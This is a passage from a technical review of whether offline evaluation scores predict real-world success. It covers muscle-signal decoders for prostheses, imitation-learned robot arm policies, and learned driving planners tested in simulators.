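| Completion time, adjusted for distance | −0.51 |
| Path efficiency | 0.74 |
| Overshoots | −0.79 |

Participants also preferred the decoders with higher offline scores.

In a companion paper, Hinson and colleagues describe the task and study how people adapted to the decoders. Participants used four forearm muscles to control the wrist and finger angles of a virtual hand. They had 20 seconds to bring both angles within 5° of a target posture and hold them there for half a second. The researchers made weaker decoders by stopping training early, when a network's error reached the level corresponding to the chosen R².

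The participants tried to compensate for bad decoding. With weaker decoders, their real wrists were further from the virtual wrist's position when they matched a target, which suggests that they had learned to aim elsewhere. They also worked harder, and one wrist flexor muscle was about 45% more active with the weakest decoder than with the best. But even after at least ten practice rounds, they completed fewer targets with the weaker decoders. Adding a second task, spelling words backwards, lowered completion by a similar proportion at all three decoder levels.

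### Decoders trained on other people

A decoder usually learns from its user's practice contractions, but some recent systems learn from other people's data instead. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes one such system, a wristband developed at CTRL-labs, part of Meta's Reality Labs. An earlier version of the paper reports collecting training data from thousands of people and testing the decoders on users outside that group. Hariri and colleagues report that in the published tests, new users reached a median of 0.66 targets per second in a navigation task and wrote 20.9 words per minute by making handwriting movements.

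Fitting the handwriting decoder to an individual improved its decoding performance by a further 16%. Hariri and colleagues point out that this gain does not establish that people would also write better when using the decoder.

In one experiment, able-bodied participants used three controllers calibrated on their own practice contractions and six calibration-free controllers trained on data from 306 other people. Offline accuracy was 84% to 91% for the calibrated controllers and 60% to 73% for the calibration-free ones. Yet participants completed 67% to 68% of their targets with the calibrated controllers and 65% to 73% with the calibration-free ones. Across all nine controllers, the rank correlation between offline accuracy and completion rate was −0.27, which was not statistically significant.

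The cursor's path showed a clearer difference, and it favoured the calibration-free controllers, which had scored worse offline. Path efficiency was 63% to 66% with the calibration-free controllers and 56% to 60% with the calibrated ones, and a combined measure of path quality favoured the calibration-free group for all sixteen participants. The calibrated controllers moved the cursor somewhat faster, partly because their speed settings were fitted to each person, but the difference in path quality remained after the researchers adjusted for speed.

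The most direct comparison of the effect of calibration is between a network trained on other people and the same network trained further on five practice contractions of each gesture from the participant. The further training raised offline accuracy by 19 percentage points but completion by only 2, and the cursor travelled almost twice as far past the edge of a target before stopping.

Hariri and colleagues suggest that the extra training fitted the network too closely to a few minutes of prompted contractions in a single posture. People may contract their muscles differently when chasing a target. This explanation still needs a direct test, since the individual speed settings may also have contributed.

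### Does the range of decoders explain the disagreement?

Hinson and colleagues may have found a strong correlation because their decoders differed so much. Correlations tend to be weaker when the things compared are nearly alike. The other experiments partly support this explanation.

| Experiment | How the decoders differed | Offline scores | Correlation with completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
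| Hinson and colleagues | Length of training | R² of about 0.4 to 0.8 | r = 0.66 |
| Abbaspour and colleagues | Type of classifier | 63% to 98% | ρ = 0.87 |
| Hariri and colleagues | Training data and method | 60% to 91% | ρ = −0.27 |

Abbaspour and colleagues also tested a wide range of decoders and found a similar order offline and live. Among their four classifiers with offline accuracy above 90%, however, the rank correlation between offline accuracy and completion rate falls from 0.87 to 0.6, and the correlation with real-time accuracy falls from 0.80 to −0.2. Four classifiers are too few to establish a pattern, but offline accuracy was evidently better for identifying the bad classifiers than for ranking the good ones. Developers rarely choose between a decoder with an R² of 0.4 and one with 0.8, and the results of Hinson and colleagues don't imply that a decoder with an R² of 0.82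 would work better than one with 0.80.

A narrow range of offline scores cannot explain the results of Hariri and colleagues, because their scores spanned 31 percentage points. Completion rates differed by less than 8 points, so their order may be largely due to chance, but the differences in path quality were too consistent to be explained that way.

Why one decoder scores higher than another seems to matter as much as how much higher it scores. Hinson and colleagues used the same type of network and the same kind of recordings throughout, so a higher R² meant the network had learned more about how a person's muscle signals relate to joint angles. In Hariri and colleagues' experiment, much of the extra accuracy came from fitting the recording session. A 10-percentage-point rise in offline accuracy went with path quality 0.25 standard deviations worse, but this relationship almost vanished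 once the analysis accounted for whether a controller was calibrated.

Comparisons between people are also hard to interpret, because one person may have stronger muscles or more practice than another. Hariri and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.16) between participants' average offline accuracy and their completion rates. The results of the low-scoring participants in Jiang's experiment are therefore compatible with the findings of Hinson and colleagues, who gave each person both good and bad decoders. Someone with a low offline score may control a cursor well and still do better with a more accurate decoder.

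### What the practice recordings leave out

In a practice recording, the person usually makes separate contractions and holds each one steady. Researchers often cut off the start and end of each contraction. Abbaspour and colleagues removed 15% from each end, and Waris and colleagues kept the middle four seconds out of six. In use, people keep changing from one movement to another, and during a change the muscle signal may not match either movement.

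*Analyzing the impact of class transitions* (2022) tested six classifiers on recordings that included every change between seven kinds of contraction. It reports that linear discriminant analysis consistently did better than the others, both during transitions and in steady contractions, although offline performance was almost identical. Standard offline scores correlated with performance in steady contractions but not during transitions.

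It is less clear whether a decoder should train on transitions. Waris and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Hargrove and colleagues in which adding transitions to the training data lowered offline accuracy but helped people finish tasks sooner. Hariri and colleagues got their highest completion rate, 72.7%, after removing the start and end of each contraction from the training data. The same network trained on whole contractions reached 65.1%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two versions differed in offline accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

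Arm position also affects the signal, because the muscles change shape and work against gravity differently. In *Improving the Robustness of Real-Time Myoelectric Pattern Recognition against Arm Position Changes* (2017), Geng, Samuel and colleagues asked five people with forearm amputations to make seven movements in each of five arm positions.

| Training method | Offline accuracy | Live completion rate |
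|---|---|---|
| One arm position | 93.3% | 64.6% |
| Identify the position first, then use a classifier for it | 93.2% | 73.3% |
| All five positions together | 83.6% | 77.3% |

The method with the lowest offline accuracy had the highest completion rate, although with only five people the differences in completion were not statistically significant. The offline tests were also unequal, because the first method's score came from its best single position, while the third method was tested in all five. Testing every method offline in all five positions would have been fairer and might well have changed the ranking.

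Electrodes can also move when someone takes the prosthesis off and puts it back on. The review *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition* (2018) cites an experiment in which such shifts lowered accuracy from 93% to 87% with one set of signal features and from 90% to 81% with another. As a muscle tires, its signal typically grows stronger and moves towards lower frequencies. In one comparison of feature sets, the best reached only 85.6% accuracy when a classifier trained on rested muscles was tested on tired ones.

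Some changes appear only over several days. Waris and colleagues had ten participants steer a cursor over a week, using decoders trained on recordings from different days. Participants completed 86.3% of targets with a decoder trained on the previous session, 94.2% with one trained the same day and 98.4% with one trained on all the sessions so far. Offline, the decoders trained on several days had the highest error, 5.0%, compared with 1.0% for same-day training. But the offline multi-day decoders were trained without the current day's recordings, which the live ones included, so the two results come from different decoders.

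The previous-session and same-day decoders had offline errors of 1.6% and 1.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but their completion rates differed by 8 percentage points. Offline accuracy was so close to its maximum that it could reveal little of the effect of using older training data.

Users also change over time. The review describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which the error from training on one day and testing on another levelled off after about four days in able-bodied people and nine in amputees. An offline score from someone's first session may therefore be a poor predictor of their control two weeks later.

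### Can other offline measures do better?

*A Multi-Variate Approach to Predicting Myoelectric Control Usability* (2021) tested 32 measures computed from people's training recordings against six aspects of live use. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor. The best single predictor of throughput was feature efficiency, a measure of how well individual signal features separate the movements.

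A combination of two other measures did much better. The first was the size of the cluster formed by each movement's snippets, which is smaller when the person repeats the movement consistently. The second was the average signal strength. Together they raised the predicted R² for throughput by 166%. The practical value depends on the starting point, since the same percentage increase would raise R² from 0.10 to 0.27 or from 0.30 to 0.80. The study was exploratory and had many measures to choose from, so the best combination needs testing on new users.

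Another option is to score decoders on signals recorded during live control instead of practice contractions. *Neural Recording Power Optimization Through Machine Learning Guided Resolution Reconfiguration* (2025) did this for five people steering a cursor with their muscles. The researchers wanted to save power by using fewer electrode channels, so they removed channels from five minutes of live recordings and calculated how far the cursor would have strayed from the target. When they repeated the test live, the offline estimates turned out to be clearly too optimistic for a single channel. People could then steer along only one axis, and their repeated attempts to correct the cursor took it further off course. The original recordings contained no such attempts, because all the channels had been working.

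### Amputees with fitted prostheses

Even a live cursor test leaves out sweat, the weight of a prosthesis and the changing pressure of the socket on the arm. *Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics* (Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues, 2017) tested seven men with forearm amputations who wore a motorised hand and wrist. The men took the Southampton Hand Assessment Protocol, which scores 26 everyday and abstract tasks from 0 to 100, and a test in which people move wooden blocks over a barrier, usually for one minute.

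Two men with offline accuracies between 70% and 75% scored 27 and 47 on the Southampton test. Two others scored just below 40, although one had an accuracy below 70% and the other above 85%. The block test relies mainly on two grips and opening the hand. One man moved 5 blocks with a decoder that recognised these movements 89% of the time, while another moved 12 with a decoder that recognised them 79% of the time.

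Seven people are too few for a reliable correlation, and they differed in other ways besides their decoders. The offline scores also came from decoders trained in one arm position and tested in two others, whereas the prostheses used decoders trained in all three.

When Vujaklija and colleagues recorded the training and test data in the usual laboratory way, without the prosthesis and in a single arm position, offline accuracy averaged over 90%. But most of the men could not finish the clinical tests wearing the prosthesis until the researchers retrained the decoder.

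People with other impairments may be less able to compensate for a decoder's errors. *Human-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Control of an Arm-Support Robot to Improve Reaching*, a 2025 study of stroke survivors, notes that a stroke can make muscles activate together in unwanted patterns, which may limit how much someone can adjust their signals during a movement. If able-bodied people can control a device well with an inaccurate decoder, that is therefore only weak evidence that a stroke survivor could.

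## How well do offline scores predict success on real robot arms?

An autonomous robot arm has no user to compensate for its errors, as the wearer of a prosthetic hand might. Training on more demonstrations usually lowers the arm's error on held-out data and raises its success rate. But this error has been a poor guide for choosing between saved versions of one model, repeated training runs, or different types of model.

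### Choosing a saved version

Training software saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. In most machine learning, developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the hold-out set. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this rule on simulated robot arms in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, usually called robomimic after its software. Experienced operators recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, 10% of which were held out. The researchers then ran each checkpoint 50 times to see which succeeded most often.

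The table gives average success rates, in percent, for a network with a memory of recent observations.

| Task | Input | Checkpoint with lowest hold-out loss | Last checkpoint | Most successful checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a square nut over a peg | Object positions | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Fit a square nut over a peg | Camera images | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | Object positions | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
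| Pass a hammer between two arms | Camera images | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

Across these cases and four more with a network without memory, the checkpoint with the lowest loss did 57% to 100% worse than the most successful one. A summary by the Stanford AI Lab rounds this to 50 to 100%. The last checkpoint did only 12% to 35% worse. The larger drops come from simulation, although Cowling cites them as results on a robot. On a real arm, Mandlekar and colleagues tested only the last checkpoint.

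The loss was lowest early in training, typically 100 to 300 epochs into runs of 600 or 2,000 epochs (an epoch here is a fixed number of weight updates). In many runs, the success rate kept climbing long after the loss began to rise. A larger hold-out set did not help. With 30% of the nut task's demonstrations held out, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded 2.7% of the time, while the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time.

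The last column somewhat overstates performance because it reports the highest of many noisy results. Each training run with object positions as input had 40 checkpoints. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 74%, the best score over 50 attempts would still be expected to land in the high 80s. Luck could therefore explain most of the difference between the last and best checkpoints on the nut task, but it cannot explain a success rate of 7.3%.

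Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) got less discouraging results in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* when choosing between training settings. They trained more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated tasks, such as running on two legs or hammering a nail. They then simulated a developer who tries 25 settings and keeps the one with the best score. One score was the squared error of the policy's actions in the demonstrator's situations. Another measured how far the situations the policy reached in its own rollouts were from those in the demonstrations.

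The policies chosen by comparing situations earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. Choosing by action error worked less well, though for some combinations of task and training method the chosen policies still earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward. Computing the scores on held-out rather than training demonstrations made little difference, so the advantage of comparing situations must come from looking at the ones the policy itself reaches. This requires rollouts, but nobody has to judge whether they succeed.

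Action error was also biased when Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose between three training methods. Choosing by action error gave about the same performance as behaviour cloning even where another method was better, probably because behaviour cloning trains a policy to minimise that same error.

### How much does the number of demonstrations explain?

Cowling tested four types of policy. ACT, which predicts 100 commands at a time, and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and the larger π0.5 are vision-language-action models that had already trained on other robot data. Each type learned from 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, usually in several runs that differed only in random seed. The comparison covers 82 finished models and 930 rollouts.

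Every model type improved with more data. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100, while π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 with only 12. Hold-out error also fell with more data, so within each type, models with lower error tended to succeed more often.

Cowling then asked whether hold-out error told us more about success than the number of demonstrations did. For each type, a simulation gave every model the average success rate of all the models trained on the same number of demonstrations, then drew 5,000 sets of random results. By design, hold-out error in these simulated results carries no information about success beyond the number of demonstrations.

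| Type of policy | Correlation of error with success (ρ) | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among models with the same number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

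The first two columns of figures are almost the same, and none of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, so a developer could have ranked the models just as well by counting demonstrations.

The last column is weaker evidence against hold-out error than it looks, because most models had only ten rollouts and the differences between ACT's seeds were small enough to be chance. There may have been no real difference between those seeds to predict. SmolVLA's seeds differed by more than chance. With 200 demonstrations, its four seeds moved the arm from its rest position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts, but their hold-out error varied by only about 1%.

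Loss on the training demonstrations was misleading for comparing datasets. A model can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so the models trained on the least data had the lowest training loss and the least success. For ACT, the correlation between training loss and success was +0.86.

The amount of data may also explain a more favourable result by Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, and then on demonstrations by a two-armed robot. As the hours of video increased, the loss on held-out video fell and the robot completed more of its tasks, and they report a strong correlation between the two. However, they compared only five amounts of video, and ranking the models by hours alone would have given the same order. The result is still useful for deciding whether to collect more video,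 but it gives little reason to think that the loss could be used to pick the better of two models trained on the same 20,000 hours.

### Arms that never start

Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest hold-out error of any policy type with 200 demonstrations, yet it did worst on the bench. It succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all dataset sizes. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its rest position. The same happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and in none of ACT's or π0.5's.

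Held-out demonstrations cannot contain the failure where a policy never starts moving, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The closest frames are at the start of a recording, when the operator has not yet begun and the arm is still. The correct prediction for these frames is to stay still, so they improve the offline score of a policy that never starts. In the recording, the demonstrator soon moves and the images change. When the policy is in control and holds still, the next image looks the same as the last, so it holds still again. A driving policy trained by imitation has a similar problem when it stays stopped at a green light.

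How far ahead a policy plans may also matter. Diffusion Policy carried out 24 steps at a time, less than a second of movement, so a whole plan could fit inside the idle period at the start. ACT's plans lasted more than three seconds. Plan length cannot be the full explanation, because SmolVLA and π0.5 both carried out 50 steps at a time and only SmolVLA got stuck.

Cowling cut the idle frames from the start of the recordings and retrained Diffusion Policy. Its success rate rose from 5% (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49% (34 of 70), and across all the models trained on trimmed recordings, the arm failed to start in only 9% of rollouts. These models had slightly higher hold-out error, but their hold-out set also lacked the idle frames, which are easy to predict, so the errors before and after trimming are not directly comparable. Still, the offline scores gave no indication of a tenfold improvement.

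Another difference in behaviour was not apparent from offline scores. Two Diffusion Policy models that used a running average of their weights started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for two models trained without averaging. Hold-out action error differed by at most 1.5% within each of the study's 11 pairs of models with and without averaging. Two pairs are too few to attribute the difference in rollouts to averaging, since separate training runs can differ by chance.

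Hold-out error was more closely related to success after the arm started moving than to whether it started. Among SmolVLA rollouts that started, its correlation with success was −0.81, while its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. The errors of SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both models predict 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), and so were their success rates once the arm had started (71% and 73%). Over all rollouts, however, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

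The amount of data probably also explains much of the −0.81 correlation. SmolVLA's hold-out error tracked the number of demonstrations almost perfectly, so the correlation does not show that error can distinguish better models from worse ones when they are trained on the same recordings.

To detect this failure offline, Cowling proposes showing the policy the opening frames, in which the arm is at rest, and checking whether its predicted commands would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared the results of this test with how often the arms actually start. For trials on the robot, Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from success among the rollouts that did start.

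### Why the loss can rise while the actions improve

Hold-out loss and hold-out action error are the same kind of measure for ACT, which learns by comparing predicted actions with demonstrated ones. Diffusion Policy learns by repairing actions that the training program has deliberately corrupted. SmolVLA and π0.5 use flow matching, a related method. In simplified form, the program computes

noisy action = demonstrated action + σ × noise

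where σ sets the amount of corruption and the noise has a variance of 1. The network has to work out the noise, which amounts to guessing the original action:

predicted noise = (noisy action − guessed action) / σ

The loss is the squared error of the predicted noise, averaged over many values of σ. An error in the guess counts more when σ is small, because the formula divides by σ. The action error measures only the final action the policy produces after refining pure noise.

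Suppose the demonstrator moved the arm 10 millimetres in a held-out frame, and the most similar training example has a movement of 11 millimetres. A network that has trained for a long time pulls every noisy input towards 11, so its action is 1 millimetre off. When σ is 0.1, that error gives a loss of (1 / 0.1)², or 100. An early checkpoint may have learned only to leave lightly corrupted actions alone. If it predicts no noise, its average loss at this σ is 1. Starting from pure noise, though, it might produce a movement of 14 millimetres, which is 4 millimetres off, so the later checkpoint acts better despite a loss 100 times as high.

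Cowling found this pattern in 700 checkpoints saved during training. The hold-out loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA was lowest at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value by the end. Meanwhile, the action error stayed about level when there were few demonstrations, but with 200 it fell by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA. Stopping at the lowest loss would have left the action error up to 41% higher than at the end of training.

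Cowling's explanation is that these networks partly memorise the training actions, as others have found for diffusion policies trained on small datasets. Something similar may have affected Mandlekar and colleagues' results. Their networks with memory predicted a mixture of bell curves, and a narrow curve centred slightly off the demonstrated action has a very high log loss. When running the networks, the researchers replaced each curve's learned width with a tiny fixed value, so much of what raised the loss had no effect on the robot.

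The loss also does not depend on how many refinement steps a policy takes when it runs. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that more steps steadily raised the success of flow-matching policies on a simulated tool-hanging task without lowering their validation loss. The paper suggests that the extra steps bring actions closer to those in the demonstrations.

The point at which hold-out loss starts to rise can also distort comparisons between datasets. *λ0* (2026) trained a model for humanoid robots on subsets of human recordings, and the hold-out loss reached its minimum later with more data. Comparing final losses therefore mixes the effect of the data with the effect of training past the minimum. Comparing the lowest losses avoids this, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss still may not control the robot best.

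Cowling considers hold-out action error a sound way to decide when to stop training. But the live tests used only finished models, so they do not show whether success rises as action error falls during training.

### Sixty-seven scores for plugging in a cable

Another measure of the same recordings might predict success better than loss or average error. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) searched for such a measure, using a task in which a robot hand had to pull a network cable out of one socket and plug it into another. They trained 281 policies of seven types and ran about 1,700 trials on the real robot. In most of the systems, one learned policy grasped the plug, ordinary programmed motion carried it to the other socket, and a second learned policy inserted it.

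The policies varied widely in quality. One type, iDP3, takes a 3D point cloud of the scene as input. Removing the points outside the area around the plug raised its picking rate from 0% to 100%.

For the offline analysis, the researchers ran each policy on 50 frames from each held-out demonstration and computed 67 measures from its predictions. These included validation loss, distance from the demonstrated path, smoothness, and how much the predictions varied when repeated. The researchers compared the measures of grasping policies with how often the robot picked up the plug, and the measures of insertion policies with how often it inserted a plug it had already picked up.

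With 67 measures and several groups of policies, some strong correlations would appear by chance. Abbas and colleagues therefore accepted a correlation only if it remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, came from at least ten policies and kept its sign when they left out any one policy. Five measures passed, all in a group of 21 iDP3 insertion policies. They were the predicted path's average speed, length, length ratio, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and spectral power (the strength of its oscillations). Their correlations with success were between −0.70 and −0.80, so policies that predicted short, smooth paths inserted the plug more often. For the same 21 policies, validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success.

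The five measures had correlations with each other of between 0.82 and 0.99, so they are in effect one measure. Abbas and colleagues offer a plausible reason why it works, which is that a policy whose predictions jitter from frame to frame makes the hand hover at the socket, out of line with the hole. But a policy that never moves would predict the smoothest path possible, so Cowling's idle Diffusion Policy might score very well. A team should therefore check first that its policies move.

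None of the 67 measures predicted success at picking. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail when the fingers first touch the plug, an event that replaying the recordings cannot reproduce. No measure was reliable in groups that mixed policies using camera images with policies using 3D points.

The number of live trials behind these correlations varied widely between policies. The researchers often stopped testing a clearly failing policy after two or three trials, while one grasping policy had 117. The smoothness measure should therefore be better at identifying bad insertion policies than at ranking good ones.

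### Scoring only the moments that matter

*Critical Interval MSE*, which counts errors only in the stretches that decide the outcome, computes its score in four steps:

1. An AI agent that can interpret video watches each held-out demonstration and marks these stretches. It follows the same instructions for every task and sees no labelled examples.
2. The program combines predictions as the robot would. If the robot averages overlapping plans, the program does too. For example, if three successive plans give 10, 12 and 11 millimetres for the current step, it uses 11.
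3. It allows small differences in timing, so that a policy which closes the gripper one step late does not get a large error for an otherwise correct movement.
4. It takes the median squared error over the marked frames.

The researchers compared this score with ordinary squared error for 27 policies on 49 simulated tasks. Across all 27 policies, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for squared error and −0.87 for the new score. Choosing the policy with the lowest squared error gave a selection regret of 42.5 percentage points, while choosing by the new score gave zero. The table shows results for groups of policies that differed in only one respect.

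| What differed | Policies | ρ, all frames | ρ, critical intervals | Regret, all frames (points) | Regret, critical intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Method of fine-tuning | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 | 0 |
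| Pretrained vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 | 0 |

Marking the intervals accounts for most of the improvement. By itself, it moved the overall correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while averaging plans or allowing for timing moved it only to about −0.67. The marks need not be exact, since the correlation held up when the researchers shifted them by up to 40% of their length. The timing allowance and the number of plans to average were the values that worked best on the same 27 policies, so −0.87 may slightly overstate the correlation. Other reasonable values also did better than ordinary error.

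The score was less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. With new backgrounds and table textures, its correlation was −0.66, about the same as ordinary error's (−0.68). On tasks missing from the training data, the score improved the correlation from −0.36 to −0.69, but the policy selected with it still succeeded 12 percentage points less often than the best one.

The researchers tested four tasks on a real arm, once with new objects and once in new surroundings. *Critical Interval MSE* selected the best policy in four of these eight comparisons, and ordinary error did so in two. Each comparison involved only four policies, so a random ranking would be entirely correct one time in 24. The policies also differed in how much data they had trained on, the same factor that could explain Cowling's correlations.

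Offline scores predicted success better for pouring water and moving a computer mouse than for folding a towel and pulling out a plug. For the towel and plug tasks, different people recorded the training and hold-out demonstrations. A policy that has learned one person's way of folding gets a large error when compared with another person's demonstrations, even if it folds just as well.

The metric in *Critical Interval MSE* also cannot recognise a successful method that no demonstrator used, and the paper describes it as less suitable for long tasks that need planning or memory. It would probably also fail to detect arms that never start. Ignoring the idle frames at the start removes the reward for staying still, but the remaining frames all show an arm that is already moving.

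### What can one robot show?

Cowling's results show that the policy with the lowest hold-out error does not always work, but they come from one ball, one arm and one room, so they cannot show how often it fails. The explanation, that demonstrations never contain a failure to start, applies to any robot, while the 96% figure is specific to that bench and training recipe.

Offline error can fall with more training data in one laboratory and rise in another. In Cowling's experiments, every type of policy had lower hold-out error with more demonstrations. In the simulations for *Critical Interval MSE*, policies trained on more data tended to have higher ordinary error but also to succeed more often.

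Conditions within one laboratory can also affect success rates. When the lighting changed, one of Abbas and colleagues' camera-based systems went from 4 insertions in 10 trials to 1 in 16, and another went from 9 in 10 to 8 in 13. A system using 3D points succeeded in all ten trials under each lighting condition. The three systems ranked the same in both conditions, but the differences between them grew with the change in lighting. Offline scores computed on the original recordings could not have changed.

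The objects' starting positions can also affect the result. Across all of Cowling's models, success ranged from 22% on the hardest of the ten ball layouts to 45% on the easiest. The two hardest layouts were also the furthest from any ball position in the smallest training set. With only ten layouts, Cowling could not tell whether that distance or something else caused the failures, such as the ball being partly out of the camera's view.

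## Do offline driving scores predict driving?

Driving policies usually learn from recordings of human drivers, as robot arms learn from demonstrations, but they also share the road with people who react to them. If a car hesitates at a junction where the recorded driver did not, the driver behind may brake or overtake, and the recording contains neither response. Testing a poor policy in traffic is dangerous, so researchers have mostly compared offline scores with driving in simulators. The correlations they found range from negative to very strongly positive, depending on what the offline score measures and which policies they compare.

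### Steering errors in a simulated town

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first large comparisons of offline scores with driving performance. They used CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather, and trained 45 networks to steer from camera images and a navigation command such as "turn left". The networks differed in depth, loss, protection against overfitting, and the amount and type of training data. They learned from the demonstrations of a program that knew the map and the position of every car and pedestrian. This program also supplied the throttle and brake values, so the networks predicted only steering.

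The researchers saved each network at up to 11 points during training. They measured its steering error on recordings, then tested it on 25 drives through a town and weather absent from the training data. The table shows how closely each offline error and the success rate follow a straight line, as measured by Pearson correlation. It omits the signs of the correlations, and each figure covers only the half of the networks with the lowest values of that error.

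| Offline error | Recordings | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Forward camera, with noise added to the driving | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Left, straight or right wrong | Forward camera | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | Forward camera | 0.64 |

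The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the forward camera would see if the car had turned off course. To score well on these images, a network must predict the steering that would bring the car back. Like noise added to the driving, the images put off-course examples in the hold-out set as well as the training data.

The thresholded error improves the score without new recordings. It counts a frame as wrong if

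|predicted steering − demonstrated steering| ≥ 0.1 × |demonstrated steering|

Suppose a network's steering is off by 0.03. The thresholded error counts the frame as right in a turn where the demonstrator steers 0.5, because the tolerance is 0.05, but as wrong on an almost straight road where the demonstrator steers 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.002. Squared error treats the two frames alike, although a small error matters less in a sharp turn. A few large misses can also dominate the average squared error, whereas the thresholded error counts each of them once.

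The threshold is so strict that a network that completed 96% of its drives in the training town was still "wrong" on 89% of the frames. The score is therefore useful for comparing networks but not for estimating how well they will drive.

Adding up errors over successive frames should expose a steady drift to one side, but it did not improve the correlation. Neither did giving more weight to errors at high speed.

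Codevilla and colleagues also simulated a developer choosing one setting at a time, such as the loss or the network's depth, in each of two towns. Choosing by thresholded error picked the best driver in 10 of these 12 choices, and choosing by squared error did so in 6. Their reported success rates imply an average selection regret of 2.0 percentage points for thresholded error and 7.3 for squared error. However, each success rate comes from 25 drives, so a single drive changes it by 4 points, and several of the "best" networks won by only one drive.

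Two networks had similar offline errors, but one completed most of its drives and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the main visible difference between them was one large, brief error during a turn.

Average accuracy hides poor performance in turns on real recordings too. Codevilla and colleagues scored three existing networks on videos from real dashboard cameras. The weakest network was 78% accurate overall and the strongest was 83% accurate, but in turns their accuracy was 32% and 51%. Nobody drove a car with these networks, so we don't know whether accuracy in turns would have predicted how well they drove.

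### Accurate forecasts and poor driving

Newer policies usually output a planned path, and a separate controller turns it into steering and braking. The nuPlan benchmark, built from 1,300 hours of real driving, gives these plans an offline score by comparing them with the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. Its closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulations and rewards progress, comfort and a safe distance from other cars. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the closed-loop score to zero.

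Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following traffic that dates from 2000. IDM keeps to the centre of a lane and sets its acceleration to

a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap it should keep. The car speeds up unless it is already near its target speed or too close to the car in front. The values a and δ are set by hand.

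| Planner | Method | Offline score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network, given the lane's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own motion | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that simulate 15 possible paths and pick one | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
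| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned corrections to the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77 without the hybrid, which Dauner and colleagues designed to do well on both scores. IDM loses points offline when it picks a different lane from the human driver, even if that lane is just as safe. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane correctly, but in simulation its small errors accumulate until it leaves the road.

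The hybrid planner, PDM-Hybrid, is the clearest evidence that the offline score can measure something irrelevant to driving. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. PDM-Hybrid lets a network adjust only the part after those two seconds, which raises the offline score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drives. When the network could adjust the whole path, the offline score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. An early version of the hybrid beat 24 other teams to win the 2023 nuPlan contest, which averaged one offline score and two closed-loop scores.

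The closed-loop scores may somewhat favour rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, points out that the simulated traffic also follows a version of IDM, so the IDM planner shares its assumptions. This cannot explain most of the result, because IDM scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. PDM-Closed has a different advantage, because it chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's score.

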